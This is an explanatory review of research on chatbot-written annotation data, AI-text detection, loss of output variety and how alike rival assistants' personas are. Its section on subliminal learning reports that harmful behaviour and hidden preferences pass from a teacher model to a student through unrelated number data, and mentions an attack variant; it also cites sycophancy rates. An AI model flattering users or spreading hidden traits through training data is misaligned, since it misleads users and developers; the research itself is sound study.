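Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark for Multi-Granularity AI-Text Detection*, studied text that falls between fully human-written and fully AI-written. They had language models rewrite nearly 16,000 human-written documents in eight steps each. The first step changed 15% of the sentences, and by the last, every original sentence had been changed. At each step, the model either polished, paraphrased, restyled, shortened or expanded the sentences. The researchers then ran several detectors on every version.

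Two of the detectors flagged these shares of student essays:

| Sentences rewritten by a model | RADAR | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 16.3% |
| 15% | 33.7% | 19.7% |
| 25% | 36.2% | 11.1% |
| 40% | 45.2% | 10.1% |
| 50% | 42.8% | 7.9% |

Fast-DetectGPT flagged human-written essays twice as often as essays that a model had half rewritten, so a vendor that rejected every flagged essay would throw out honest work at a higher rate than half-rewritten work. RADAR did better on rewritten essays, but it also flagged more than a quarter of the human-written ones. On government reports, RADAR flagged almost nothing, whether a person had written the report or a model had rewritten every sentence.

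The type of editing affects detection, as well as the amount. Detection was particularly hard at the 50% step, where the model shortened sentences. Shortening may remove some of the padding that makes chatbot text recognizable. A contractor who tells a chatbot to be brief could make its text harder to detect without meaning to.

Detectors are also less reliable when a person has revised a model's draft. In tests for *LLMTrace* (2025), detectors were accurate on texts that a model had continued or filled in, but did much worse on model text that people had edited. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detection in Russian text, concludes from earlier work that human editing reduces detectors' accuracy more than switching to a different model does.

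It also points out that the human texts in these earlier studies had no brief, required sections or set length. Contractors, by contrast, follow detailed guidelines. If the guidelines ask for an overview, clear headings and a courteous tone, an answer written without a chatbot may still look much like ChatGPT's. A detector's false positive rate on student essays is therefore a poor guide to how many honest contractors it would flag.

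*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that experienced users can detect AI text accurately and robustly. But the study was meant to find the upper limit of human ability, so it relied on five people who had passed a performance test, often used language models and had experience editing their output. Earlier studies had found that the average person can't reliably recognise AI text. Having reviewers judge the work on OpenAI's projects is sensible if they resemble those five people, but nobody has published a test of how often the reviewers are right.

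### Scoring choices instead of text

Software that detects chatbot-written text can't help when a contractor submits only a choice between two answers. If a chatbot made that choice, its preferences could still pass to the model being trained. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to favor its own answers and those of models trained to write like it.

Filtering judgments by whether annotators agree can make this worse. NVIDIA collected three to five judgments of each pair of answers in its 2025 dataset and kept the three that agreed most. If three of five annotators had consulted the same chatbot, the filter could have kept their judgments and discarded the two from annotators who hadn't. Wang and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

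*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) offers a way round the problem. Its method builds on peer prediction, a family of methods that score workers by comparing their answers, without knowing the right ones. It gives credit only for agreement between workers that a chatbot's answers can't explain.

The buyer first asks a chatbot to choose between A and B on the same questions that the workers answered. It then puts the questions on which the chatbot chose A in one group and those on which it chose B in another. Within each group, the scoring has three steps:

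1. Take a question that the worker answered and pick another worker who answered it too. The first worker gains a point if the two agree.
2. Pick a different question from the same group that the second worker answered. The first worker loses a point if their answer to the original question matches the second worker's answer to this one.
3. Repeat this for the worker's other questions and take the average, weighting each group by its share of the questions.

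The second step removes agreement that comes from luck or from a general habit of choosing A. Suppose that, on a group of questions where the chatbot chose A, honest workers choose A 60% of the time and two honest workers agree 80% of the time. Their answers to two unrelated questions would match 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, so their average score is 0.80 − 0.52 = 0.28.

Workers who copy the same chatbot always answer A in this group. A copier matches an honest worker 60% of the time, whether they are answering the same question or different ones, so the score is zero. Two copiers always agree, even on unrelated questions, so they score zero too. A simple count of agreements would have ranked the copiers (100%) above the honest workers (80%).

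When there are more than two possible answers, the data determine which pairs count as agreement. For answers h and l, on questions where the chatbot answered k, the method calculates

Δ(h, l | k) = P(h, l | k) − P(h | k) × P(l | k)

P(h, l | k) is how often one worker gives h and another gives l on the same question. The product is how often that would happen by chance. The pair counts as agreement if it happens more often than it would by chance. On a five-point scale, "A is clearly better" and "A is slightly better" might count as agreeing.

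The method assumes that the questions are independent and of the same kind, and it treats the workers as interchangeable when it learns which answers agree. It guards against every form of cheating only if the buyer's chatbot answers account for nearly all the correlation between a cheat's chatbot answers and everyone else's answers. Zhang and colleagues tested this condition on real labels with five language models and found that it generally fails. Even two answers from the same model stay correlated after the buyer has allowed for a third answer from that model.

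The method can catch people who sometimes do the work and otherwise copy a chatbot or answer at random, under a weaker assumption. After accounting for what the buyer's chatbot explains, honest workers' answers must share more information with one another than copiers' answers share with those of honest workers or other copiers. This held in the tests when the buyer used the same model as the copiers, but a buyer may have to guess which model they used. The method does not offer the same protection against a worker who forms an opinion, looks at the chatbot's answer and then blends the two.

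Zhang and colleagues then tried the method on 10,461 comparisons of model answers by Prolific workers. They replaced some workers with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. The table shows how often each method scored a real worker above a cheat, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Method | Average | Result exceeded in 90% of trials |
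|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction that allows for GPT-4's answers | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Peer prediction without a chatbot's answers | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Statistical estimate of each worker's error rate | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Simple agreement | 0.65 | 0.40 |

The older methods ranked cheats above honest workers more than half the time in their bad trials. The new method's advantage was much smaller on three sets of labels for hateful, offensive or toxic comments, where it averaged 0.85 to 0.94 and ordinary peer prediction averaged 0.84 to 0.92. The new method usually beat ordinary peer prediction even when the buyer had a chatbot's answers to only half the questions, and a fifth could be enough when people and the chatbot had clearly different tastes.

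These results come from simulated cheaters added to real data. Zhang and colleagues had to treat all the original workers as honest, although some may have used chatbots. The simulated cheaters also used GPT-4 for every question, which makes them easier to detect than people who use chatbots occasionally, who seem to be more common on Prolific. Peer prediction also needs several people to answer the same question, so OpenAI couldn't have used it on most of InstructGPT's comparisons, which only one contractor judged.

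### What gets through

Reviewers who look for dashes, repetition and haste will catch the contractors who make the least effort to hide their chatbot use. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 answers, people wrote 900 and a chatbot wrote 100. The usual signs appear in 60 of the chatbot's answers and 45 of the human ones. If reviewers reject all 105, the developer receives 895 answers, including 40 from the chatbot. The chatbot's share falls from 10% to about 4.5%, and a second reviewer looking for the same signs would find nothing wrong with the remaining answers.

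The 40 aren't a random sample of what the chatbot wrote, because some contractors will have told it to write more plainly and others will have removed the dashes or rewritten the opening. But the order of the points, the choice of examples and the overall judgment may still be the chatbot's. Meanwhile, the 45 honest contractors who write like a chatbot have lost their work, and perhaps their jobs.

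Such screening removes a chatbot's most recognisable habits first. If a developer screened for em dashes, pasted chatbot answers are a poor explanation for its model's frequent use of them. Pasted answers could more easily pass on to another company's assistant the habits that reviewers don't look for, such as which considerations an answer raises and how strongly it favours one side.

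## What chatbot-written answers do to the variety of data and models

An answer pasted from a chatbot may be correct, polite and well organised, so a reviewer who sees only that answer has little reason to reject it. But people who ask the same chatbot the same question get similar replies, so a dataset built from many such answers is less varied than one in which people wrote their own.

### Overlap between summaries

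Veselovsky and colleagues measured this loss of variety in the summaries of medical abstracts from their second Prolific experiment. They compared summaries using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come in between. In its usual form, the score is

ROUGE-L = 2 × (number of words in the shared series) / (total words in both texts)

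One of the abstracts described a Danish study that found no link between a measles vaccine and autism. Two invented sentences about it, "The vaccine did not raise the risk of autism" and "The vaccine did not increase autism risk", share five words in the same order ("the vaccine did not risk"). Counted in both sentences, these make up 10 of the 16 words, so the score is 63%. Because the score measures similarity of wording, it would fall to 22% if the second sentence were "Researchers found no link between the jab and autism", which means much the same but shares only "the" and "autism" with the first.

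The homogeneity of a group of summaries is the average score from comparing each summary with the others of the same abstract. It was 45.6% (confidence interval 43.2–48.2%) for summaries that the researchers' classifier labelled synthetic and 27.1% (26.8–27.4%) for those it labelled human.

Some of this gap may come from the classifier, which had learned to recognise ChatGPT's style and so would tend to pick out summaries that resembled ChatGPT's and therefore one another. Copying from the abstract is a less likely explanation, because people seem to have done it more than the chatbot did. In the first Prolific study, among summaries whose writers had copied text, 29% of those labelled human shared at least a fifth of their text with the abstract, compared with 9% of those labelled synthetic.

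A moderate amount of chatbot text has a smaller effect on a whole dataset than the two percentages suggest. If 35% of summaries are synthetic, only about 12% of pairs consist of two synthetic summaries. The researchers didn't report how much synthetic summaries overlap with human ones, but if they overlap as much as two human summaries do, average homogeneity rises from 27.1% to 29.4%.

Quality control can increase the synthetic share, because chatbot summaries tended to keep more of the abstracts' key terms than human ones did. This was true whether the researchers identified chatbot summaries with the classifier, by workers' own admissions or by strict checks. If reviewers who look for key terms accept 60% of synthetic summaries and 50% of human ones, a batch that was 35% synthetic becomes 39% synthetic.

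In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey of researchers who collect such data, 44 had seen signs of language model use, and 14 of those had noticed that different workers' answers were very alike. More had noticed an AI-like style, perhaps because it can be spotted in a single answer.

### Tone and ideas

Chatbot text can also change the tone of a dataset. Zhang and colleagues surveyed Prolific participants about their use of language models and also compared model-written answers with human answers from three surveys that predated ChatGPT. The models' answers were more alike and more positive, especially when they described social groups in response to sensitive questions. The models also used more neutral and abstract language. The human answers were more emotional, according to Zulkey, and contained more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans.

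This finding is more relevant to how similar assistants are than word overlap is, because an even, positive tone is part of an assistant's persona. But survey respondents are free to be rude, while contractors who write for an assistant have guidelines on courtesy, so the contractors' own answers are probably closer in tone to a chatbot's.

Many contractors may use a chatbot for only part of an answer. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) tested this kind of help with 38 writers hired through Upwork, who wrote 300 essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT. When working with a model, writers could press Tab to see five possible continuations, which they could accept, edit or ignore. They asked for suggestions about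 nine times per essay and accepted one roughly 70% of the time. The models supplied about a third of the text.

The researchers had another model reduce each essay to its key points, then compared the key points using ROUGE-L. Average similarity was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the InstructGPT increase over writing alone, about 8%, was statistically significant.

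Keystroke records showed which points came from the writers and which from the model. The writers' own points were about as varied with InstructGPT as with GPT-3, but InstructGPT's points were more alike than GPT-3's. The five continuations it generated for a single request also overlapped more, by an average of 0.20, against 0.11 for GPT-3. These differences suggest that post-training narrowed the model's output, although the two models may have differed in other ways. The results also suggest that a contractor who uses a chatbot for one paragraph can still write the others in their own way. However, the experiment covered only single sessions, and people who work with a chatbot every day might gradually start to write like it.

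### The distance between two rivals' data

Even if chatbot-written answers reduce the variety within a developer's dataset, they don't necessarily make it more similar to a competitor's.

Suppose that developers A and B each collect a dataset in which a chatbot wrote a share s of the answers. Let H_A and H_B describe how often each kind of answer occurs in the two human-written parts, and let C describe the same for the chatbot. The full datasets are then

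P_A = (1 − s)H_A + sC

P_B = (1 − s)H_B + sC

The chatbot's part is the same in both, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other:

P_A − P_B = (1 − s)(H_A − H_B)

A common measure of the distance between two such distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences:

D = ½ Σₓ |P_A(x) − P_B(x)|

D runs from 0, when the two datasets are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. Here x has to be a kind of answer, such as one with headings. If x were an exact text, D would be close to 1 for almost any two datasets, because people rarely write the same long answer twice. Every difference shrinks by the factor 1 − s, so D does too.

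Now suppose that a share r of each human part comes from a common pool of workers, who write in the same way for both developers. That part cancels out too. If D₀ is the distance between the answers of the workers that A and B don't share, then

D = (1 − s)(1 − r)D₀

With a starting distance of 0.40, s of 0.35 and r of 0.5, the result is 0.65 × 0.5 × 0.40, or 0.13.

The table shows this with hypothetical rates of heading use. A's separate workers use headings in 70% of answers, B's in 30%, the common pool in 50%, and the chatbot in 80%.

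| Who writes the data | A's answers with headings | B's answers with headings | Distance D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate workers only | 70% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Separate workers, with 35% from the chatbot | 73.5% | 47.5% | 0.26 |
| Half separate workers, half common pool | 60% | 40% | 0.20 |
| Both changes together | 67% | 54% | 0.13 |

Changing the chatbot's 80% to 10% would lower the number of headings in both datasets but leave the distances unchanged. Both datasets move towards the chatbot's habits, whatever those habits are.

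The result depends heavily on s, which is unknown for commercial training data. The 35% used here is close to the estimate for medical summaries on Prolific. At 1%, roughly the rate in Prolific workers' ChatGPT histories, chatbot text alone would reduce the distance only from 0.40 to 0.396.

A shared vendor doesn't guarantee a high r, because work that the same person does under opposite guidelines adds nothing to it.

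Unequal chatbot use can push two datasets apart. If 35% of A's answers come from the chatbot and none of B's do, and there is no common pool, A moves to 73.5% while B stays at 30%, and the distance grows to 0.435. If only B's workers use the chatbot, the distance falls to 0.225, less than when both groups use it. The distance grows or shrinks depending on whether the chatbot's habits pull one developer's data away from the other's or toward it.

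Workers may also use different chatbots. If A's workers paste from one that uses headings 80% of the time and B's from one that uses them 60% of the time, the distance is 0.33 rather than 0.26. That is still less than 0.40, because the two chatbots differ less than the two workforces do. *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), a study of creative answers from several models, notes that earlier studies often examined only GPT models, and discusses the possibility that variety would return if writers all used different language models. But PsyPost's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* describes an experiment by Wenger and Kenett in which different models' creative answers were significantly more alike than people's. Models from the same company were the most alike. So two groups of workers who prefer different chatbots could still make their clients' datasets more similar.

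The formula describes raw data, but developers change data before and during training. A filter may remove more chatbot answers from one dataset than from the other. One developer might train its model on each answer three times while the other uses each answer only once or mixes the answers into a much larger collection. Later training can also reward or discourage the habits a model learns from these answers. A distance of 0.13 between two datasets therefore doesn't mean that the finished assistants will be 0.13 apart.

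### Preference for typical answers

Preference training can narrow a model's answers even if no annotator uses a chatbot. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute part of this to typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar and predictable text. They model the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

The first term is the answer's real merit. In the second, π_ref is the probability that a pretrained model gives the answer, which serves as a measure of how typical it is. A positive α means that annotators reward typical text for being typical. (The researchers' version also has a noise term.)

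They estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a predecessor of NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset. Annotators had rated the two answers in each pair equally correct, but the more typical answer tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using those from another pretrained model, GLM 4.5 Base. An answer that was more typical than its rival by one standard deviation of the differences had about 1.4 to 1.5 times the odds of being rated more helpful that it would have had if the two were equally typical.

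Even when two answers are equally correct, the more typical one may be clearer, and annotators may have been rewarding its clarity. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. These datasets are weaker evidence about human taste because their pairs weren't matched for correctness, and GPT-4 rather than people judged one of the datasets.

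With the standard penalty, of strength β, the ideal result of training on this reward is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

When several answers are equally good, only the first factor separates them, and any γ above 1 favours the answer that was already most common. Suppose that a pretrained model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If γ is 2, these become 66%, 24% and 11%. If γ is 4, the first joke rises to 87% and the third falls to 2%. (The researchers estimated α from the average probability per token, while this formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so their estimates don't give a value of γ directly.)

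Zhang and colleagues give a real example of such repetition. A model was prompted five times for a joke about cars, and every response was that the car had a flat tyre because it ran over a fork in the road.

Typicality bias makes two models more alike only if they already lean strongly the same way. If one pretrained model gives an answer 70% of the time and another gives it 80% of the time, a γ of 4 raises these rates to about 97% and 99.6%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 3. But if the rates start at 60% and 40%, they move to about 84% and 16%, and the gap grows from 20 points to 67. Pretrained models that learned from much of the same internet text probably share many of their most likely answers. If so, annotators' ordinary preference for familiar text could make rival assistants converge without a shared vendor.

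The evidence for typicality bias is about which answers people prefer, and the experiments on its effects mostly looked at the variety of jokes, stories and other answers. They didn't test whether the bias gives assistants the same traits or makes them describe themselves the same way.

### Where a model loses variety

The makers of Olmo 3, a family of open models, published its training data and the model versions saved after each training stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used these in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* to track how the models' answers lost variety during training. They gave 13 versions the same prompts from 15 sets of tasks, collected 16 answers to each prompt, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

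The Think line of models was first trained to imitate about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line started from the resulting model and was trained to imitate about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several OpenAI models. Both lines then went through preference training and reinforcement learning. A third line, RL-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

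The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety:

| Line | After imitation | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | No such stage | No such stage | −7 | 93% |

The broader examples seem to have restored some of the variety that imitating two models had removed. But the two sets of examples also differed in other ways, and any further training might have restored some variety, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of sources. Even so, the Instruct models had lost slightly more variety than the Think models by the end.

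The answers became more alike in meaning, while their vocabulary stayed varied or became more varied. On a story-writing task, the Think models' score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while their score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A check for repeated phrases might therefore miss the similarity in meaning that imitation produced here.

Some of the lost variety was an improvement, because wrong answers vary widely and the models gave fewer of them. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop in variety remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following instructions. Judges also preferred the finished models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time.

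*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), by contrast, cites work by Liu in which imitation preserved variety and preference training reduced it. The Olmo results suggest that the stage that removes the most variety may depend on how varied the imitation data was, which could explain the disagreement. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models have the opposite problem, with answers more varied than the texts they were supposed to match.

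Olmo 3's makers deliberately chose imitation data written nearly all by models. A commercial dataset with a few pasted chatbot answers among many human ones should lose much less variety. Karouzos and colleagues also compared each model's answers only with that model's other answers, so their figures don't show whether Olmo 3 came to resemble the models it imitated, in persona or anything else.

A small number of examples can still give a model a recognisable habit. Hamilton and Mimno, also cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied an open model that kept writing stories about someone called Elias and a lighthouse. They traced the pattern to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. This is unusually direct evidence that specific examples caused a habit, though the habit concerns the content of fiction and not the assistant's own manner. Such habits can also distinguish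 models. Google's Gemma models tend to call their characters Elara, while several others tend to use Elias.

### Training on the output of earlier models

If developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier ones, the least common kinds of text in the original data can disappear, which researchers call model collapse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites studies by Shumailov and colleagues and by Seddik and colleagues that found this loss.

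Chance alone can start the loss of variety. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 contains a dry joke. A sample of 1,000 answers then has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of containing none. A model trained only on a sample without dry jokes is less likely to write them, and the next model trained on its output is less likely still. Common kinds of answer are very unlikely to disappear this way, because one that makes up 10% of the data will appear in practically every sample of that size.

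The danger is greatest when each model's output replaces all the earlier data, and researchers dispute how well such conditions match commercial training. If half of every new dataset is fresh human writing, dry jokes keep appearing at an average rate of at least one in 2,000. Keeping the old human data or selecting model answers for quality or variety has a similar effect.

Contractors who paste chatbot answers could take part in such a cycle without knowing it. For example, a developer might train an assistant partly on ChatGPT's answers, contractors might use that assistant to write data for another developer, and so on. But Padmakumar and He found that writers' own text stayed as varied as before, which suggests that people can keep adding variety even when they use a model.

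Model collapse mainly makes a model's output less varied and, in severe cases, less accurate. It could remove an unusual tone and other rare features, but it wouldn't necessarily give two assistants the same persona. If each developer trained only on its own model's output, the models could lose different features by chance.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Some experiments show that one model can acquire another's preferences from data that never mentions them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, did this with lists of numbers:

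1. They took a model and instructed it to love owls. This was the teacher.
2. They had the teacher continue sequences of numbers, and removed any output that contained something else.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the original model, the student, to imitate the remaining sequences.
4. They asked the student questions such as "What's your favorite animal?"

According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models named their teacher model's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code. Numbers from a teacher trained to behave harmfully made the student give harmful answers.

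These experiments are more directly relevant to persona than the experiments on variety, because they test a model's stated preferences and behaviour. The trait can also appear unprompted. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that such a student may mention owls when answering everyday questions.

But teacher and student usually have to start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues found that a student based on GPT-4.1 nano picked up preferences from numbers generated by a teacher based on the same model, but a student based on Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did not. The effect also occurred between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which the researchers think OpenAI trained from the same earlier version.

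They also proved a theorem that helps to explain this. In a simplified case, the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small change, Δ. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by ηJᵀJΔ. The part of that change that points in the teacher's direction is proportional to

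Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher, whether the input is about owls or numbers. If the two models start with different parameters, Δ is no longer small and the argument no longer holds.

Later work has found the effect to be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving a model's original parameters unchanged and adding a small adjustment to them. The effect was weak or absent when the adjustment was too small or too large, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters instead. They also did not find it in Llama 3.1.

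The effect also depended on context. In one experiment, the teacher's favourite animal was the wolf, and the student's training included Qwen's standard opening instruction, which states the model's name and maker. When the test included the same instruction, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of answers, compared with 9% before training. Without the instruction, it mentioned them in 13%. Nief and colleagues couldn't examine the GPT experiments in the same way, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works.

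More complex traits may be harder to pass on. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the original method clearly passed on a simple preference in only one of four models, and failed with a belief such as "AI is superior to humans". An assistant's warmth or its way of refusing a request is arguably closer in complexity to that belief than to a simple preference such as a favourite animal, though none of these experiments tested a whole persona.

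OpenAI, Google and Anthropic pretrain their own models, so hidden signals of this kind are unlikely to carry traits from ChatGPT to Gemini or Claude. Such transfer is more plausible between models from one company, or when a developer builds on a model that a competitor has released. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, did pass traits between unrelated models with a variant of the method, but they designed it as an attack.

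A model can learn the visible habits of pasted chatbot answers by imitation, whatever its starting point, so these answers can affect another company's assistant even without a hidden signal.

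## How alike the assistants' personas are

To find out how alike rival assistants are, researchers have compared finished models' traits, answers to open-ended questions and wording. They found that the traits are broadly alike, but that the leading companies' models are easy to tell apart by their wording.

### Ranking 144 traits

The most direct comparison of traits is *Same Voice, Different Lab* (Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, 2026). They tested nine models from nine developers: GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 Fast, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 Thinking, Ministral 14B, Trinity Mini and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3. Their list of 144 traits, taken from an earlier study, includes "methodical", "patient", "poetic", "foolish" and "sycophantic".

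In each trial, a model received an instruction to adopt one of two named traits for the conversation without saying which. The base version of GLM-4.5 Air, which has had no post-training, then judged which trait the answer showed. The researchers hoped that a base model would be less biased than a finished assistant. Each tested model went through 10,256 trials, almost as many as the 10,296 pairs that 144 traits can form.

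The researchers turned the judge's decisions into Elo scores, a system from chess in which a win raises a trait's score and a loss lowers it, with larger changes when the result is unexpected. They then ranked each model's traits by score and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

The average correlation across the 36 pairs of models was 0.763. It was lowest for Qwen3 and Trinity Mini (0.636) and highest for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 (0.906). The formula helps to show what these numbers mean:

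ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a trait's ranks in the two models, and n is 144. A correlation of 0.763 corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) difference of about 29 places, and 0.906 to 18 places. If the two rankings were unrelated, the typical difference would be 59 places.

Agreement varied along the list. The table gives the average spread (standard deviation) of a trait's rank across the nine models:

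| Trait's average rank | Spread, in places | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 9.2 | Structured, systematic, precise |
| 21–50 | 18.5 | Technical, elaborate, confident |
| 51–100 | 22.5 | Reflective, decisive, verbose |
| 101–144 | 15.7 | Excitable, passionate, competitive |

"Structured" ranked first for six of the nine models, and "foolish" and "sycophantic" were among the last 15 traits for all nine. The rankings differed most for traits such as "poetic" (a spread of 36.8), "contemplative" (34.9) and "playful" (31.1). Random rankings would give a spread of about 40, so the models' rankings of "poetic" varied almost as much as they would by chance.

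Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because a trait can average a place in the top 20 only if nearly every model ranks it high, whereas it can land in the middle if some models rank it high and others low. But the middle group's average spread of 22.5 is only a little over half what chance would give.

Krishna and colleagues also compared assistant-like traits, such as "precise" and "practical", with creative ones, such as "humorous" and "artistic". All nine models scored higher on the assistant-like traits. Grok, Qwen3 and Ministral came closest to a neutral score of 1,000 on the creative traits, while GPT-5.1 had the lowest average, 757. On the usual Elo scale, a trait with that score would beat an average trait about one time in five.

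### How much likeness is 0.76?

The researchers ran the same test on OpenAI's older GPT-4o and found a correlation of 0.831 with GPT-5.1. By this measure, GPT-5.1 was more like Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 than like its predecessor. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, "patient" rose from 79th place to 17th, and "poetic" fell from 29th to 124th.

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was colder and more mechanical. The test used the slightly later GPT-5.1, so the comparison isn't exact, but the complaints suggest that two assistants with a correlation of 0.83 can still feel very different to users. Most pairs of rival assistants are probably less alike, since their average correlation is 0.76.

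Two models' rankings can also differ a lot and still be highly correlated. If two models put the same 72 traits in the top half of the list and the same 72 in the bottom half, but ordered each half at random, their correlation would be 0.75. The real models agree more closely than this at the top of the list and less closely about which half some traits belong in. Even so, almost any sensible assistant would rank "precise" above "foolish", and easy choices like that raise the average.

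The judge, GLM-4.5 Air, may have raised the measured similarity further. If it tends to rate any tidy answer as structured, "structured" will win too often for all nine models, and their rankings will look more alike than they are. The researchers acknowledge that the judge may have been biased, and they didn't repeat the test with a second judge.

They also tested only single replies, although an assistant's manner can change over a long conversation. To save money, they mostly used smaller or cheaper versions of models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 rather than Opus 4.5. They expected the results to hold for the larger versions but didn't check.

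The biggest limitation is that the test forces a choice between named traits, unlike an ordinary conversation, so a trait near the bottom of the ranking can still appear in practice. A model told to be either methodical or sycophantic may choose to be methodical and still flatter a user who hasn't mentioned either word. In OpenAI's own evaluations, which Krishna and colleagues cite, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to just under 6% with the newer model.

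### Evidence from inside three models

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a method that didn't depend on a choice between named traits. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and recorded the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it writes. They then used the average activations for each role to work out the main ways the roles differed.

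In all three models, the largest difference was between fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, and roles such as reviewer and consultant. The roles fell in nearly the same order along the line between these two extremes, with a correlation above 0.92 between any two models. When the models answered as themselves, their activations lay almost at the reviewer and consultant end.

The other differences between roles were less consistent across models, and the models' default characters weren't quite the same. The traits closest to Gemma's default included "calm" and "methodical", while Qwen's included "pensive" and "educational" and Llama's included "patient" and "diplomatic". These results fit the trait rankings, in which the models were alike in being structured but differed in temperament. But Lu and colleagues studied only open models, so their results can't show whether ChatGPT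 and Claude have the same internal arrangement.

### Answers to the same open-ended question

In 2024, Bruce Maxwell, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, noticed that students in an online course were handing in exam answers with the same phrases and even the same commas. He mentioned this to a former student, Liwei Jiang, who decided to test whether different models write alike, according to The Hechinger Report.

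*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports its main results for 25 models, each of which answered each of 100 open-ended questions 50 times. The questions came from real conversations with chatbots. One asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

To compare answers, the researchers used a program that turns a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

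cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The similarity score is 1 when the lists of numbers representing two answers point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Answers to the same question from two different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored 0.81, and both described a range of phone cases with the words "Elevate your iPhone with our". Answers from a single model were usually more alike, with an average above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

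Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each question and found that, on average, about eight different models had written them. If every model had its own distinct way of answering, all 50 would come from one model.

The best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the answers appeared to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

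### The re-analysis

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the metaphor test with 15 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and also examined original answers shared by Jiang and colleagues. They found the map misleading, because two dimensions captured only 25–41% of the variation between answers in their own data. When they had a language model label what each answer compared time to, the supposed second group almost disappeared. Only 3.3% of the original answers mentioned weaving.

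The river, however, appeared in 90.2% of the original answers and 80.5% of the new ones. The two-group description was wrong, but models from rival companies overwhelmingly used the same metaphor. "Time" was an unusually favourable example because it was one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may simply be reproducing a human habit.

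Schaeffer and colleagues' more damaging criticism concerns the similarity scores. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated questions as a reference point, and these score only about 0.11. But two answers to the same question share a topic, a rough length and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same question, such as one calling time a river and another calling it a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72.

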